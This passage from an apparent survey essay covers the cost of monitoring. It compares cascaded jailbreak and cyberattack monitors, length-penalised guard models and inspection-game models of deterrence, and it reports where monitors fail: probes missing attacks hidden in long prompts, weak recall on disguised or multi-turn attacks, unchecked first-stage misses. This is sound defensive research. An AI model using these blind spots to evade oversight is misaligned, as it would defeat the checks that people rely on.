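| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

Most of the savings follow from the cost formula, which adds the first stage's cost to the second stage's cost times the share of traffic it receives. In the two-stage cascade, the first model costs about a third as much as the second and sends on about 10% of traffic, so the average cost is 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 of the second model's. The first stage accounts for 77% of that. The whole system costs 5.4 times less than the single classifier, but a newer model and better software had already cut the cost by a factor of three, so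 the cascade itself contributes a factor of about 1.8. Replacing the first stage with a nearly free probe that sends on 5.5% of traffic lowers the average to 0.055, about an eighth of the original cascade's.

The low-compute probe screens exchanges and also contributes to the final score of those it escalates. In the last version, that score is 55% the probe's and 45% the classifier's. The two are combined because they make different mistakes, and on about 7,000 recorded jailbreak attempts, the combination worked better than either alone.

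Cunningham and colleagues report the number of weaknesses found instead of recall. Almost all real traffic is harmless, so the refusal rate is close to a false-alarm rate, and 0.05% is very low. The evidence on robustness is weaker than it looks in the table, because the last three systems had two, five and one serious weaknesses in 198,000 to 569,000 attempts per system, and differences that small could be chance. Still, the fortyfold saving seems to have brought no visible loss.

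Google DeepMind's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* directly reports recall on requests for help with cyberattacks. Its cascade runs a probe first and uses a Gemini model when the probe's score falls between two thresholds. The table shows three monitors, each used alone.

| | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Selected probe | Simple linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms, ordinary prompts | 0.3% | 0.7% | 1.1% |
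| False alarms, harmless security questions | 14.1% | 6.7% | 11.4% |
| Recall, short attacks | 91% | 91% | 86% |
| Recall, attacks inside very long prompts | 94% | 97% | 1% |
| Recall, attacks spread over several turns | 86% | 74% | 37% |
| Recall, attacks a model has disguised | 79% | 58% | 52% |

The selected probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as the language models. It matches Flash on plain attacks but does much worse on disguised ones, so the saving is most useful on easy prompts. When the probe passed 8% of prompts to Flash, the weighted error was lower than with either model alone, although the error bars are wide. Passing on more than the best share raised the error again, because where the probe was confident, its verdicts were better than Flash's.

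The researchers also describe a cascade that beats Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost. If the first stage is nearly free, that would mean sending on about 2% of prompts, while sending on 8% would cost about a twelfth as much as Flash. The two figures presumably describe different thresholds, unless the prompts sent on were shorter than average.

### Guards that reason briefly

A guard model is a language model trained to judge whether a prompt or a reply is harmful, and some guards reason in writing first. Liu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *GuardReasoner-VL*, train one for text and images with the reward

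$$r = \frac{r_{\text{safety}} - 1}{\min(l,\beta)^2}.$$

Here $r_{\text{safety}}$ is 1 if the verdicts on both prompt and reply are right and 0.5 if only one is, $l$ is the length of the reasoning as a fraction of the maximum, and $\beta$ is a cutoff. A fully correct answer scores zero at any length. With one verdict wrong, the guard loses 12.5 points at a length of 0.2 and about 3 at 0.4, so the reward encourages longer reasoning after mistakes, but only up to the cutoff.

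Liu and colleagues also trained a version of their guard that uses fewer tokens. On harmful prompts, its average F1 was 1.3 points lower for the smaller model and 1.6 points lower for the larger. The larger model lost less than 0.1 points on text but 6 points on images alone, from 70.8 to 64.8. The guard was already weakest on images, so an average can hide a larger loss on hard items.

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *GuardReasoner-Omni*, do the reverse and charge only for success. If both verdicts are right, the reward of 1 falls by

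$$\beta\tanh\!\left(\frac{\max(0,\,L-L_{\text{target}})}{L_{\text{target}}}\right),$$

where $\beta$ is now the largest possible penalty. A correct answer at twice the target length loses 76% of $\beta$, and a wrong one loses nothing for its length. Training uses only items on which the guard's sampled verdicts disagree. This choice happens to soften the GRPO problem with easy questions, because most groups then contain both right and wrong answers, and correctness accounts for most of the spread in rewards.

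*Safety Through Reasoning* (2025) found that guards trained with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, generally had lower recall on harmful items, even without a length penalty. Its best GRPO model averaged 1.1% lower F1 than a guard trained only to imitate a stronger model's reasoning. Adding a length penalty could lower recall further.

Dropping the written reasoning may reduce computation further. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026) finds that a small classifier that reads each item once performs about as well as a far larger reasoning guard, and that adding a chain of thought to a given model doesn't raise accuracy and can lower it. According to the paper, current benchmarks may be too easy to show a benefit from reasoning. *RealGuard* (2026) keeps the intermediate steps but runs them as internal updates instead of text, which cuts reasoning tokens by a factor of 82 to 167.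 Its largest model takes 57 milliseconds per item and scores 82.8 in F1 on user requests, while an earlier guard of the same size that reasons in text takes 792 milliseconds and scores 81.0.

### A learned penalty or a hand-set cascade

Nobody seems to have compared length penalties and cascades on the same traffic. A length penalty shortens what a large model writes, but the model still has to run on every item. A cascade avoids running the large model on most items, which is why putting a probe in front of a classifier cut computation by a factor of 40, while the length penalties above mostly cut it by between a third and a half. The two can also be combined, and the added saving depends on each stage's share of the computation. Halving the second stage's computation would have saved only about 12% of the total in Anthropic's first cascade, where the first stage accounted for 77%, but would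 save nearly half in the version with a probe.

A cascade is easier to adjust because the operator can move a threshold during an attack, whereas changing a per-token penalty usually means retraining the monitor. A monitor penalized for each step may also learn to stop early on items where further steps don't help. A cascade with two thresholds sends those items to a stronger system, which helps if a model that reads the text can classify items that the probe can't.

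The learned penalty has the advantage of failing gradually. A guard that reasons briefly about a disguised scam has still read the whole message with its full network, and may catch it. In a cascade, a scam that the first stage passes as harmless gets no further check. A first stage built on the simple linear probe, at the threshold used in Google's tests, would have missed 99% of the attacks in long prompts, even though Flash catches 94% of them. A lower threshold would have caught some of the missed attacks but sent more harmless traffic to the second stage. The misses would not have shown up in the second stage's records, because those attacks never reached it.

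An operator can look for such misses by sending a random 1% of the messages that pass the first stage to the second. In the marketplace cascade, the first stage passes 5,000 scams per million messages, so the sample would contain about 50 of them and require roughly 2% extra computation. If only one message in 1,000 is a scam, the first stage misses just 50 per million, and the sample would contain half a scam on average. Anthropic instead set its first-stage threshold so that the vast majority of attacks its testers had already found would go on to the second stage. That works for rare attacks too, but only if the first stage scores new attacks much like the old ones.

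## Do ordinary classifiers already behave as if learning were costly?

Designers add length penalties and cascades deliberately, but they train most classifiers with no cost for attention. People usually assume that such a classifier learns whatever best reduces its loss. Economists can test this assumption with a method called revealed preference. They can't see how much attention a person paid, so they infer it from the person's choices. For a classifier, they train it several times with different penalties for errors, record its mistakes, and check whether some hidden cost of learning would explain them.

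### Two conditions on a classifier's mistakes

One condition concerns how the classifier uses what it has learned. Take all the items that got the same prediction and switch every one of them to some other prediction. If the loss falls, the classifier was misusing its own information. Write $P(a,y)$ for the share of items with prediction $a$ and true label $y$, and $L(a,y)$ for the loss. For every prediction $a$ that the classifier uses and every alternative $a'$,

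$$\sum_y P(a,y)\,L(a,y) \;\le\; \sum_y P(a,y)\,L(a',y).$$

Caplin, Martin and Marx (2025), in *Modeling Machine Learning*, call this loss calibration. The quick marketplace monitor satisfies it. Its 125 flags lose 45 points in false alarms, but passing all those messages would lose 400. Its 875 passes lose 100 points, but flagging them all would lose 855. The test considers only switching all the flags or all the passes, because an outsider who sees the predictions can't tell what finer distinctions the monitor could have made.

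The other condition compares what the classifier learns under different losses. Let $G_{mn}$ be the lowest loss, scored by loss function $m$, that anyone could reach with the information the classifier acquired when trained on loss function $n$. If the classifier chooses from a fixed menu of things it is able to learn, its own choice should always be best, so $G_{mm}\le G_{mn}$. If learning also has a cost $K$, the comparison becomes

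$$G_{mm}+K_m \;\le\; G_{mn}+K_n.$$

Nobody can observe $K$, but it cancels when these inequalities are added around a cycle. For two loss functions this leaves

$$G_{11}+G_{22} \;\le\; G_{12}+G_{21},$$

and with more loss functions the same must hold for every cycle. In words, no reshuffling of what the classifier learned across its loss functions may lower the total loss. Andrew Caplin and Mark Dean proved in 2015 that if a decision maker meets both conditions, some cost of learning explains its behavior, and if it fails either one, none does.

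Suppose that training on the marketplace's usual penalties produces the quick monitor, and training with both penalties doubled produces the careful one. At the usual penalties, the quick monitor loses 145 points per thousand messages and the careful one would lose 34. A fixed menu can't explain this, since careful reading was evidently possible and would have lost fewer points. A cost of learning can explain it, because the two monitors lose 145 + 68 = 213 points in total, and swapping them would raise the total to 34 + 290 = 324. Careful reading must cost between 111 and 222 points more than quick reading. If training had produced the careful monitor at the usual penalties and the quick one at the doubled penalties, no cost of learning could have explained it.

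### A pneumonia detector trained three ways

Caplin and colleagues ran this test on a version of CheXNeXt, a neural network that looks for diseases in chest X-rays. They used 112,120 X-rays, of which 1.27% carried a pneumonia label, and treated the labels as correct. The network gives each X-ray a confidence score $a$ between 0 and 1, and training minimizes

$$L_\beta(a,y) = -\beta\,y\log a - (1-\beta)(1-y)\log(1-a),$$

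where $y$ is 1 for pneumonia and 0 otherwise. The class weight $\beta$ determines how heavily errors on pneumonia cases count. The researchers used weights of 0.7, 0.9 and 0.99, the last being close to what an earlier version of the network used. They trained about 400 networks at each weight (an appendix gives 480), which took roughly 1,800 hours of computing. Each X-ray's final score is an average over 96 networks, which removes most of the randomness of training.

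Class weights inflate the scores. If the true probability of pneumonia is $\gamma$, the score that minimizes the expected loss is

$$a_\beta(\gamma) = \frac{\beta\gamma}{1-\beta-\gamma+2\beta\gamma}.$$

A weight of $\beta$ multiplies the odds of pneumonia by $\beta/(1-\beta)$, so a weight of 0.99 multiplies them by 99.

| True probability of pneumonia | Best score at β = 0.5 | at β = 0.7 | at β = 0.9 | at β = 0.99 |
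|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.27% (the average X-ray) | 1.27% | 2.9% | 10% | 56% |
| 10% | 10% | 21% | 50% | 92% |
| 50% | 50% | 70% | 90% | 99% |

At the highest weight, an average X-ray should get a score of 56%. A doctor who read that as the chance of pneumonia would overestimate it by a factor of 44. The score is optimal under the loss, not a network error, and anyone who knows $\beta$ can undo the weighting by dividing the odds by 99.

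The network's scores followed this formula closely. Caplin and colleagues sorted the scores at each weight into ten groups and plotted each group's average score against its share of X-rays with pneumonia. The points fell near the predicted curves, as they would for a Bayesian who minimizes expected loss. Averaging many networks probably helped, because single deep networks are often overconfident. An overconfident classifier fails loss calibration, though relabelling its scores would fix that.

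The next table gives $G$ multiplied by 100. Each row evaluates all three sets of networks by the same loss, after correcting their scores for that loss.

| Loss used for scoring | Trained at 0.7 | Trained at 0.9 | Trained at 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0.7 | 3.750 | 3.752 | 3.762 |
| β = 0.9 | 3.349 | 3.352 | 3.362 |
| β = 0.99 | 1.365 | 1.366 | 1.370 |

In every row, the networks trained at 0.7 do best, so even at a weight of 0.99, training at 0.7 gives a lower loss than training at 0.99. This contradicts the fixed menu, which Caplin and colleagues reject with a p-value of 0.001. They also reanalyzed data from existing experiments and found that people fail the same test in several perception tasks.

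The effect is small. Giving every X-ray the same score would produce a loss of 1.540 in the bottom row. Training at 0.99 reduces that loss by 0.170, and training at 0.7 reduces it by 0.175, about 3% more. The p-value comes from resampling the X-rays' averaged scores, so it doesn't show how much retraining all the networks would change the result.

The costly-learning model barely fits. In units of 0.00001, pairing the 0.7 loss with what the networks learned at 0.9 raises it by 2.548, and pairing the 0.9 loss with what they learned at 0.7 lowers it by 2.529. The total rises by 0.019, so the cycle condition holds by a margin of less than 1% of either change. It held in 53% of the bootstrap samples. Caplin and colleagues argue that the test was still demanding because any other assignment of the three sets of networks to the three losses would have failed it. They are right that the others would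 have failed, but an assignment that swapped only 0.7 and 0.9 would have failed by the same 0.019. The comparison between 0.9 and 0.99 is much firmer, with a margin of about 5.5.

The same figures bound the differences between the hidden costs. In those units, what the networks learned at 0.7 must cost between 7.0 and 12.5 more than what they learned at 0.99, and about 2.5 more than what they learned at 0.9. The costs themselves can't be identified, because adding the same amount to all three would leave behavior unchanged.

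### When the payoffs have to be inferred too

In the pneumonia test, the researchers chose the loss, so only the cost was unknown. In *Rationally Inattentive Utility Maximization for Interpretable Deep Image Classification*, Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy (2021) ran an earlier test in which both were unknown. They trained five kinds of network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and reported results from 200 networks. The networks had the same loss but trained for different lengths of time, from 10 to 200 passes through the data. For each network, the researchers looked for a cost and a table of 100 payoffs, one for each pair of true and predicted classes, that would together make the network's errors optimal.

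So much freedom makes the test easy to pass. Payoffs and costs of zero always satisfy it, so Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy measure how far the data are from failing. All five designs passed by a comfortable margin. They still passed when the networks of each design had to share one table of payoffs, but the average margin was about 20 times smaller. The shared table is the more natural assumption for networks that differ only in training time.

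The inferred payoffs are hard to take literally. For one design, the simplest payoffs that fit are about 100 times as high for a correctly classified truck as for a correctly classified ship, which Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy interpret as the network's priorities. But in their table, when the same design is trained with steps that shrink at a different rate, the inferred payoff is 12 times as high for ships as for trucks. Many sets of payoffs fit equally well, and the simplest is not necessarily the right one.

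The model was more successful at prediction. Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy fitted it to networks trained on images with several levels of added noise, then used it to predict accuracy at levels in between. The largest error for any class was 5.9 percentage points. Such predictions could help someone avoid retraining, although the model would need to outperform the simpler method of interpolating the accuracies directly.

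### Language models as detectors

Jain and Krishnamurthy (2024), in *Interacting Large Language Model Agents*, applied the same test to language models doing monitoring tasks. In one example, a Llama-based agent grades comments on six levels, from harmless to the most extreme hate speech. The payoffs that best fit its behavior are high for correct or nearly correct grades, and highest for recognizing the most toxic comments. In another, GPT-4o mini answers questions about product reviews, and the payoffs it appears to assign to good and bad products differ more when the reviews have higher star ratings.

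Jain and Krishnamurthy conclude that the models behave as rationally inattentive agents, but the evidence is weak. The hate-speech data consist of 200 pairs of a true level and a verdict, while the test can adjust 36 payoffs and a cost for each setting it compares. In the review task, the settings are the star ratings. A one-star review and a five-star review contain different evidence, but nothing about the task makes an error more serious in one than in the other. The experiment therefore can't show whether the model extracts more information when errors are more serious, as the theory predicts. Repeating the pneumonia design with a guard model would show this. The model would be fine-tuned under several known penalties for a miss, and the test would compare what each version can distinguish.

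Other tests check whether a language model's answers are consistent, without reference to attention. In *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews (2026) proposes using these tests to evaluate models and to penalize inconsistency in training, since they need no correct labels. Suppose a marketplace monitor gives a message a 30% chance of being a scam, a 15% chance of being a gift-card scam and a 20% chance of being some other kind of scam. The last two should add up to 30%, but they add up to 35%. Someone betting against these numbers can guarantee a profit of about 1.7 cents per dollar staked, which Andrews uses as the penalty.

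A monitor can pass such a test and still be useless. For example, one that assigns every message a 10% chance of being a scam, and divides that 10% consistently among the kinds of scam, gets no penalty. Andrews notes more generally that consistent choices can serve terrible beliefs and goals. Results also vary with the wording of the prompt, the model and its version, and the subject, so *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) treats these tests as diagnostics of a particular system, not as evidence that it has stable preferences.

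### A safety measure built on attention weights

In June 2026, Nguyen and Zhu (2026), in *Divergence-based Safety Measure for Large Language Models via Rational Inattention*, took the theory inside the language model. A transformer, the usual design for such models, predicts the next word by giving each earlier word a score $s_i$ and turning the scores into attention weights:

$$\alpha_i = \frac{e^{s_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/\tau}}.$$

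This is the logistic formula with equal starting weights. Nguyen and Zhu show that these are the weights that maximize the average score plus $\tau$ times the entropy of the weights, and they treat $\tau$ as a price of attention. They then define an index of how far the result falls from "full rationality", in which all the weight would go to the word with the highest score:

$$\Delta V = \tau\log\sum_i e^{s_i/\tau} - \max_i s_i.$$

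The index measures how spread out the attention is. With two earlier words and $\tau = 8$, it is 5.5 if their scores are equal, 2.5 if one leads by 8 points, and nearly zero if one leads by 80.

The safety measure assumes an attacker who can slightly alter the numbers that represent the input inside the model. It is the largest change in the model's predictions, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, that the attacker can cause while keeping the index within a tolerance that a human operator watches. A lower value means a safer model. Nguyen and Zhu compared two small, old models, GPT-2 and GPT-Neo-125M, on sentences with an ambiguous "it". Several large changes in GPT-2's predictions, such as describing a restaurant as closed instead of open, kept the index within or close to the tolerance. With GPT-Neo, most of the large changes moved the index outside the tolerance, where an operator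 could notice them.

The measure could help to compare models, but it is linked to rational inattention mostly by a shared formula. Any system that uses these weights solves the same maximization problem, whether or not its attention is scarce. Here $\tau$ is 8 because the designers set it to the square root of the length of an internal vector. The model computes a score for every earlier word before it assigns any weights, so concentrating the weights saves no work. The penalty compares the weights with an even spread, not with the model's own average behavior, so it is an entropy penalty rather than a mutual information cost.

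The index may also be a poor guide to whether a model can be trusted. A model can concentrate its attention on the wrong word, and Nguyen and Zhu say that how concentrated attention relates to the quality of reasoning needs more study. Their estimates come from a search for harmful changes, so if the search misses the worst one, the model looks safer than it is.

### What "as if" permits

Caplin and colleagues call the hidden costs pseudo-costs because they need not correspond to electricity, time or money. They claim only that the network's errors match those of someone who finds learning costly. They suggest comparing the pseudo-costs with actual resource use to see whether the two are related.

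Ordinary features of training could produce the pattern. In an earlier version of the paper, Caplin, Martin and Marx (2022) point to code that uses the loss to decide how long to train. Training for the pneumonia networks used smaller steps whenever the loss stopped improving and ended early if it stayed flat. A loss that rewards further learning less may trigger these rules sooner.

The class weights change how much there is to gain. Raising $\beta$ from 0.7 to 0.99 multiplies the weight on pneumonia cases by 1.4 but divides the weight on all the other X-rays by 30. Since the others make up almost 99% of the data, the average weight per X-ray falls by a factor of about 14. As *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) notes, multiplying a loss by a constant changes how it trades off against obstacles to learning. Some of the effect could therefore come from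 the overall size of the loss and not from its asymmetry. (The training method used here, Adam, largely cancels such rescaling in the size of its steps, though not necessarily in the rules for stopping.)

There is also a purely statistical explanation. At a weight of 0.99, the roughly 1,400 pneumonia cases carry 56% of the total weight in the loss, compared with 3% at 0.7. The network then depends heavily on relatively few images and may learn more of their accidental features. This explanation involves no learning cost, but the revealed-preference test would still attribute the errors to one. The test uses only the resulting errors, so it can't distinguish a network that stops learning early from one that learns the wrong things.

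### Consequences for a monitor's designer

If training already acts like a cost $K$, then adding an information penalty gives a total cost of

$$K + \lambda I.$$

A monitor trained at $\lambda = 0$ still behaves as if attention were costly. If a designer sets $\lambda$ to the real price of sending a bit over a sensor's link, the monitor will learn less than that price justifies, because the implicit cost is added to the penalty. The designer can't correct for this by subtracting the implicit cost from $\lambda$ without an estimate of it in the same units. It would be safer to train monitors at several values of $\lambda$ and compare their results after subtracting what each one actually spends on sending bits.

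Penalties for errors need the same care, because they affect both what information a classifier acquires and what it does with it. In the marketplace, a miss loses five times as much as a false alarm. The designer can build in these penalties by training with a weight of 5/6 on scams and flagging any score above 50%, or by training with equal weights and flagging any score above 17%. The two monitors would flag the same messages if they learned the same things, but the pneumonia networks suggest that they might learn different things.

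Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025) found in *Misaligned by Design* that weighted training backfired in both of their applications. Training without the human's priorities and adjusting the predictions afterwards gave better results. In their explanation, the weights give the classifier the right incentive to choose between verdicts but can weaken its incentive to learn. Caplin, Martin and Marx had drawn a similar lesson from the X-rays, that equal weights might be best even for someone who considers a missed case 99 times as bad as a false alarm. However, the lowest weight in their comparison of losses is 0.7, so it doesn't include equal weights.

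Adjusting afterwards works only if the probabilities are accurate near the threshold. When a miss is 100 times as harmful as a false alarm, the monitor should flag anything with more than about a 1% chance of being bad, so it has to distinguish a 0.5% chance from a 2% chance. A designer with few bad examples should check the monitor's scores in that range before relying on them, because a classifier can be well calibrated on average and still be inaccurate there.

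## What happens when the monitored party responds?

Every calculation so far has assumed that the share of bad items doesn't depend on the monitor. That is reasonable for hospital X-rays, but scammers send more messages when they expect to get away with it. Raising the penalty on a monitor's attention may therefore increase the number of violations as well as the share that the monitor misses.

### The inspection game

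Game theorists call this an inspection game. An inspector checks whether an inspectee is following a rule, and the inspectee would gain by breaking it unnoticed. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) lists applications including arms control, tax auditing and fare evasion. The inspector wants to deter violations and, if that fails, to detect them as reliably and as soon as possible (Avenhaus, 2004, *Applications of Inspection Games*). The rewards in earlier sections take the base rate as fixed, so they give credit for detection but none for deterrence.

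Take the running example again, in which a miss loses 100 points and a false alarm loses 1. Now suppose that each item comes from a party who chooses whether to break the rule. Breaking it gains the party 9 points if the monitor passes the item and loses 1 point if the monitor flags it. Keeping to the rule gains nothing. At recall $r$, a violation is worth on average

$$9(1-r) - r = 9 - 10r,$$

so it pays below 90% recall and loses above it.

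The monitored parties can't all make the same choice for long. If nobody breaks the rule, the monitor gains nothing by looking, and the next violation gains 9 points. If everybody breaks it, the monitor flags everything and violations lose points. The game settles where some items are violations and recall is 90%, because breaking the rule and following it score equally well on average only at that recall. The violators' possible gains and losses therefore determine recall, and the penalty on the monitor's attention doesn't affect it.

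The price determines how many violations it takes to keep the monitor that attentive. An optimal inattentive detector has higher recall when bad items are more common, so the formulas for that detector can be solved for the base rate at which its recall is $r$:

$$\pi = \frac{p_P}{1 - r + r\,e^{-M/\lambda}},$$

where $p_P$ is the chance that a passed item is bad.

| λ (per nat) | Recall | Violation rate | False-alarm rate | Error cost per 1,000 items |
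|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 0.004% | 0.04% | 0.8 |
| 20 | 90% | 0.3% | 5.5% | 86 |
| 50 | 90% | 1.4% | 54% | 676 |

The table is illustrative and isn't based on data. It assumes that the monitor can't commit to a policy in advance, that all parties have the same gain and loss, that the parties know the monitor's recall, and that the monitor's estimate of the violation rate is correct. It also assumes that false alarms don't harm innocent parties.

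With the base rate fixed at 1 in 1,000, raising $\lambda$ from 10 to 20 cut recall from 99.6% to 67%. At 67% recall, a violation gains 2.3 points on average, so more parties break the rule until violations are common enough that catching 90% of them is worth the monitor's attention. Recall is the same in the first two rows, so tracking it alone would miss a roughly 70-fold rise in violations.

At $\lambda = 50$, the monitor uses so little information that it has to flag more than half of all items to reach 90% recall. Beyond about $\lambda = 60$, the violation rate falls a little, towards 1%, because a monitor that flags nine items in ten at random also deters people, but the false-alarm rate rises towards 90%. If false alarms penalise innocent people, they also weaken deterrence, because being honest no longer reliably avoids the penalty. With a 54% false-alarm rate and a loss of 1 point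 for anyone flagged, the monitor would need 95% recall to make violations unattractive.

Suppose instead that the monitor loses $k$ points for the computation used to look at an item, and that looking always reveals the truth. It is then optimal for the monitor to look at some items and skip others only if $100\pi = k$, so the violation rate is $k/100$. Doubling this penalty doubles the violation rate, whereas doubling the information penalty from 10 to 20 multiplied it by 72.

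Harsher punishment also has different effects under the two prices. If the violator's loss rises from 1 point to 9, 50% recall is enough to deter. Under the computation price, the monitor checks less often, and the violation rate stays at $k/100$. Under the information price at $\lambda = 20$, the violation rate falls from 0.3% to 0.07%, because fewer violations are enough to justify the lower recall.

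Violators can also change their methods. If the monitor catches 95% of clumsy scams and 60% of disguised ones, its average recall may look good, but a scammer who can write either kind can choose the one with a 60% chance of being caught. Deterrence therefore depends on the lowest recall a violator can find and on any effort or expense the disguise requires.

### Committing to look

The outcome improves if the inspector can announce a policy and stick to it. If the monitor's recall is guaranteed to be slightly above 90%, no party in the example has a reason to break the rule.

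Von Stengel's inspector has fewer inspections than time periods. In the smallest case there are two periods and one inspection, and a violation gains the inspectee 1 point if unseen and loses 1 if caught. The inspector's best plan is to inspect in the first period with probability 1/3 and otherwise in the second. If the inspector can't commit to a plan, the inspectee violates in the first period with probability 1/3. If the inspector commits to the same random plan, the inspectee acts legally as long as an inspection remains. Committing helps the inspector whenever even a caught violation does harm.

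This plan doesn't require the inspector to learn about violations in periods without an inspection, which suits a monitor that rarely gets feedback on the bad items it passed. However, unlike a real monitor, Von Stengel's inspector never raises a false alarm. Avenhaus and Okada (1992), in *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, allow for false alarms and still find that announcing the procedure in advance leads to legal behavior under reasonable assumptions. Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002), in their survey *Inspection games*, treat this kind of leadership as a natural fit for inspection problems.

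A commitment to monitoring is hard to keep when it works. Once everyone complies, every flag is a false alarm, so a monitor that maximizes its own reward would stop looking. Georgiadis and Szentes (2020), in *Optimal Monitoring Design*, describe an employer in the same position. If the contract works, she already knows how hard the employee is working and learns nothing useful by checking, but she has to commit to checking anyway because the effort would otherwise stop.

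A trained monitor is in a sense committed to its policy while its weights stay fixed, but retraining on recent data undoes this. If deterrence has worked, the new data contain hardly any violations, and at $\lambda = 20$ the optimal detector passes everything once the base rate drops below 0.033%. The violators then come back. One remedy is to hold the share of violations in the training data constant, whatever their share in current traffic. In the example, training at a base rate of 0.31% gives 90% recall even when real violations have almost disappeared.

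Mutual information is a poor measure of the computation this vigilance requires, because it shrinks as violations become rare and reaches zero when every item is harmless. A designer deciding whether to commit to it should count that computation directly, or use an information cost that doesn't depend on the base rate, such as the one Pomatto and colleagues propose.

### Training on the wrong reward deliberately

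The designer can also commit by training the monitor on a reward that differs from the designer's real payoffs. Suppose a miss really loses the designer 100 points, but the monitor is trained with a penalty of 200. At $\lambda = 20$, the violation rate then settles at 0.002% instead of 0.3%, and the false-alarm rate falls from 5.5% to 0.04%. The designer's total loss, counting the real penalties and the charge for attention, drops from 228 points per thousand items to less than 4.

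This distortion helps the designer because violators respond to what the monitor will do, and a monitor trained with an exaggerated penalty for misses stays attentive at lower violation rates. If the base rate were fixed, the distortion could only hurt. The size of the gain depends on the Shannon cost, which is small when the monitor watches for very rare events. With the computation price, doubling the training penalty would only halve the violations.

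### Random audits

A designer can also have a random share of items checked carefully, regardless of what the monitor's reward favors. Small audits don't deter much by themselves. If a 2% audit were the only check, it would take a loss of 441 points to deter a party who gains 9 points from a violation. Adding the same audit to a monitor with 80% recall raises total recall to 80.4%.

Random checks are mainly useful because they continue when the monitor has stopped inspecting items and its own flags can no longer show that violations have returned. The choice of items has to be unpredictable, since violators will wait out a schedule they know. *Dynamic Monitoring Design* (2022) shows that an employer who monitors a worker over time does best by checking at random moments and dismissing the worker after bad news. The checks become more precise and less frequent as the relationship goes on.

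Committing to a policy also reduces flexibility. *Commitment versus flexibility in enforcement games*, by Leshem and Tabbach, considers enforcement that can repair harm as well as prevent it. The authority can announce its policy first, or wait and match its effort to the violations that occur. A marketplace faces the same choice if it can delete scam messages before anyone reads them. A fixed policy discourages scammers but prevents the marketplace from checking more during an attack, so it may be sensible to commit to a minimum level of checking and leave the rest adjustable.

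### Contracts with costly monitoring

The inspection game treats the monitored party's gains and losses as fixed, but an employer can usually choose them along with the monitoring. Li and Yang (2020), in *Optimal incentive contract with endogenous monitoring technology*, study an employer who can't see effort but has plenty of performance data, such as recordings from a call center. Before the worker chooses how hard to work, the employer commits to a rule that sorts the data into ratings and to a wage for each rating. The employer's total cost is the average wage plus $\mu$ times the amount of information in the ratings, which can be measured by their entropy or by a function of the number of ratings.

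For any piece of data, all that matters is

$$z = 1 - \frac{p_0}{p_1},$$

where $p_1$ is its probability if the worker works hard and $p_0$ its probability if the worker shirks. Data with $z$ above zero are evidence of hard work. Li and Yang prove that the best ratings divide the range of $z$ into intervals, with higher pay for higher intervals, so even very complicated data reduce to something like "satisfactory" and "unsatisfactory".

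In their example, the worker's utility is the square root of the wage, effort lowers that utility by $c$, and $z$ is equally likely to fall anywhere between −½ and ½ if the worker works hard. With two ratings, the best cutoff is 1/6, so the top third of results earn a bonus and the rest earn nothing. The average wage is then $27c^2$. With three ratings, the cutoffs are 1/10 and 3/10 and the average wage is $25c^2$. Infinitely fine ratings would only lower it to $24c^2$. A third rating is therefore worth adding if it raises the monitoring cost by less than $2c^2$, and further ratings can save at most another $c^2$ in wages.

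In general, when monitoring costs more, employers use coarser ratings and pay a higher average wage, because with cruder evidence they have to offer larger rewards to get the same effort. For a marketplace, this suggests that closer monitoring and larger penalties can partly substitute for each other. For example, a monitor that detects less can deter as much if the accounts it closes are worth more to their owners.

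Li and Yang also extend the model to several workers and several tasks. Rating two workers individually takes at least four categories, since each can do well or badly, while rating them as a team or declaring one the winner takes only two. When monitoring is expensive enough, group evaluation is better, even if the workers' jobs are unrelated. With several tasks, the employer should monitor most closely the task the worker is most tempted to neglect.

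In Georgiadis and Szentes's model, the employer instead pays for monitoring time. She watches a noisy stream of evidence about effort and can stop whenever she likes. Her best rule, which resembles Wald's test, is to stop when the evidence reaches an upper or a lower limit. Since she can stop in only two ways, the worker receives either a base wage or that wage plus a fixed bonus. Li and Yang's employer may use more than two ratings when information is cheap, so whether a detailed rating scale is worthwhile depends on which kind of monitoring cost the employer faces.

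The two-wage result holds only if the worker is sufficiently risk-averse. With a less risk-averse worker, the employer can offer a tiny chance of an enormous bonus and do almost as well as if effort were visible. A very small audit with a very large punishment works on the same principle, but its use is limited in practice because most people can't lose that much.

In *Dynamic Contracting with Flexible Monitoring* (2019, last revised April 2026), Dai, Wang and Yang model an employer who divides a limited monitoring capacity between evidence that the worker is making an effort, which justifies a reward, and evidence that the worker isn't, which justifies a punishment. A monitor that only flags bad items looks for just the second kind, while one that also verified honest sellers would use both.

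### A simulated manager who pays for attention

These theories use models simple enough to solve on paper. Mu and colleagues instead trained a manager with reinforcement learning. In their one-step simulation, the manager announces how pay will depend on output, and the worker then chooses an effort level. Output equals effort 70% of the time and otherwise differs from it, usually slightly. The manager's reward falls by $\lambda$ for each unit of mutual information between the wage and the output.

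As $\lambda$ rose, pay flattened and profits fell faster if the worker often chose effort levels that weren't in its own interest. Such a worker responds less to incentives, so the manager gains less by measuring output carefully and stops doing so at a lower $\lambda$.

Mu and colleagues were surprised that workers gained from the manager's inattention, because a fully inattentive manager does best to pay them nothing. Workers gained only within a certain range of attention prices, and this range tended to be wider for workers who chose their effort well.

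Under an entropy penalty, profits fell below what managers would have earned by paying nothing, whereas under the information penalty they only fell towards that level as $\lambda$ rose. Someone who used entropy as a proxy for attention would have concluded that inattentive managers waste money.

A second simulation has four workers with different abilities, which the manager can't see. At each step, the manager sets hourly wages and the workers then choose their hours and their effort. A worker's output is

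$$\text{hours} \times (\text{ability} + \text{effort}).$$

The manager can observe hours and the team's total output without penalty, but it incurs separate penalties for attention to each worker's output and each worker's effort. It learned to study individual output mostly at the start, when it could use the information for longest.

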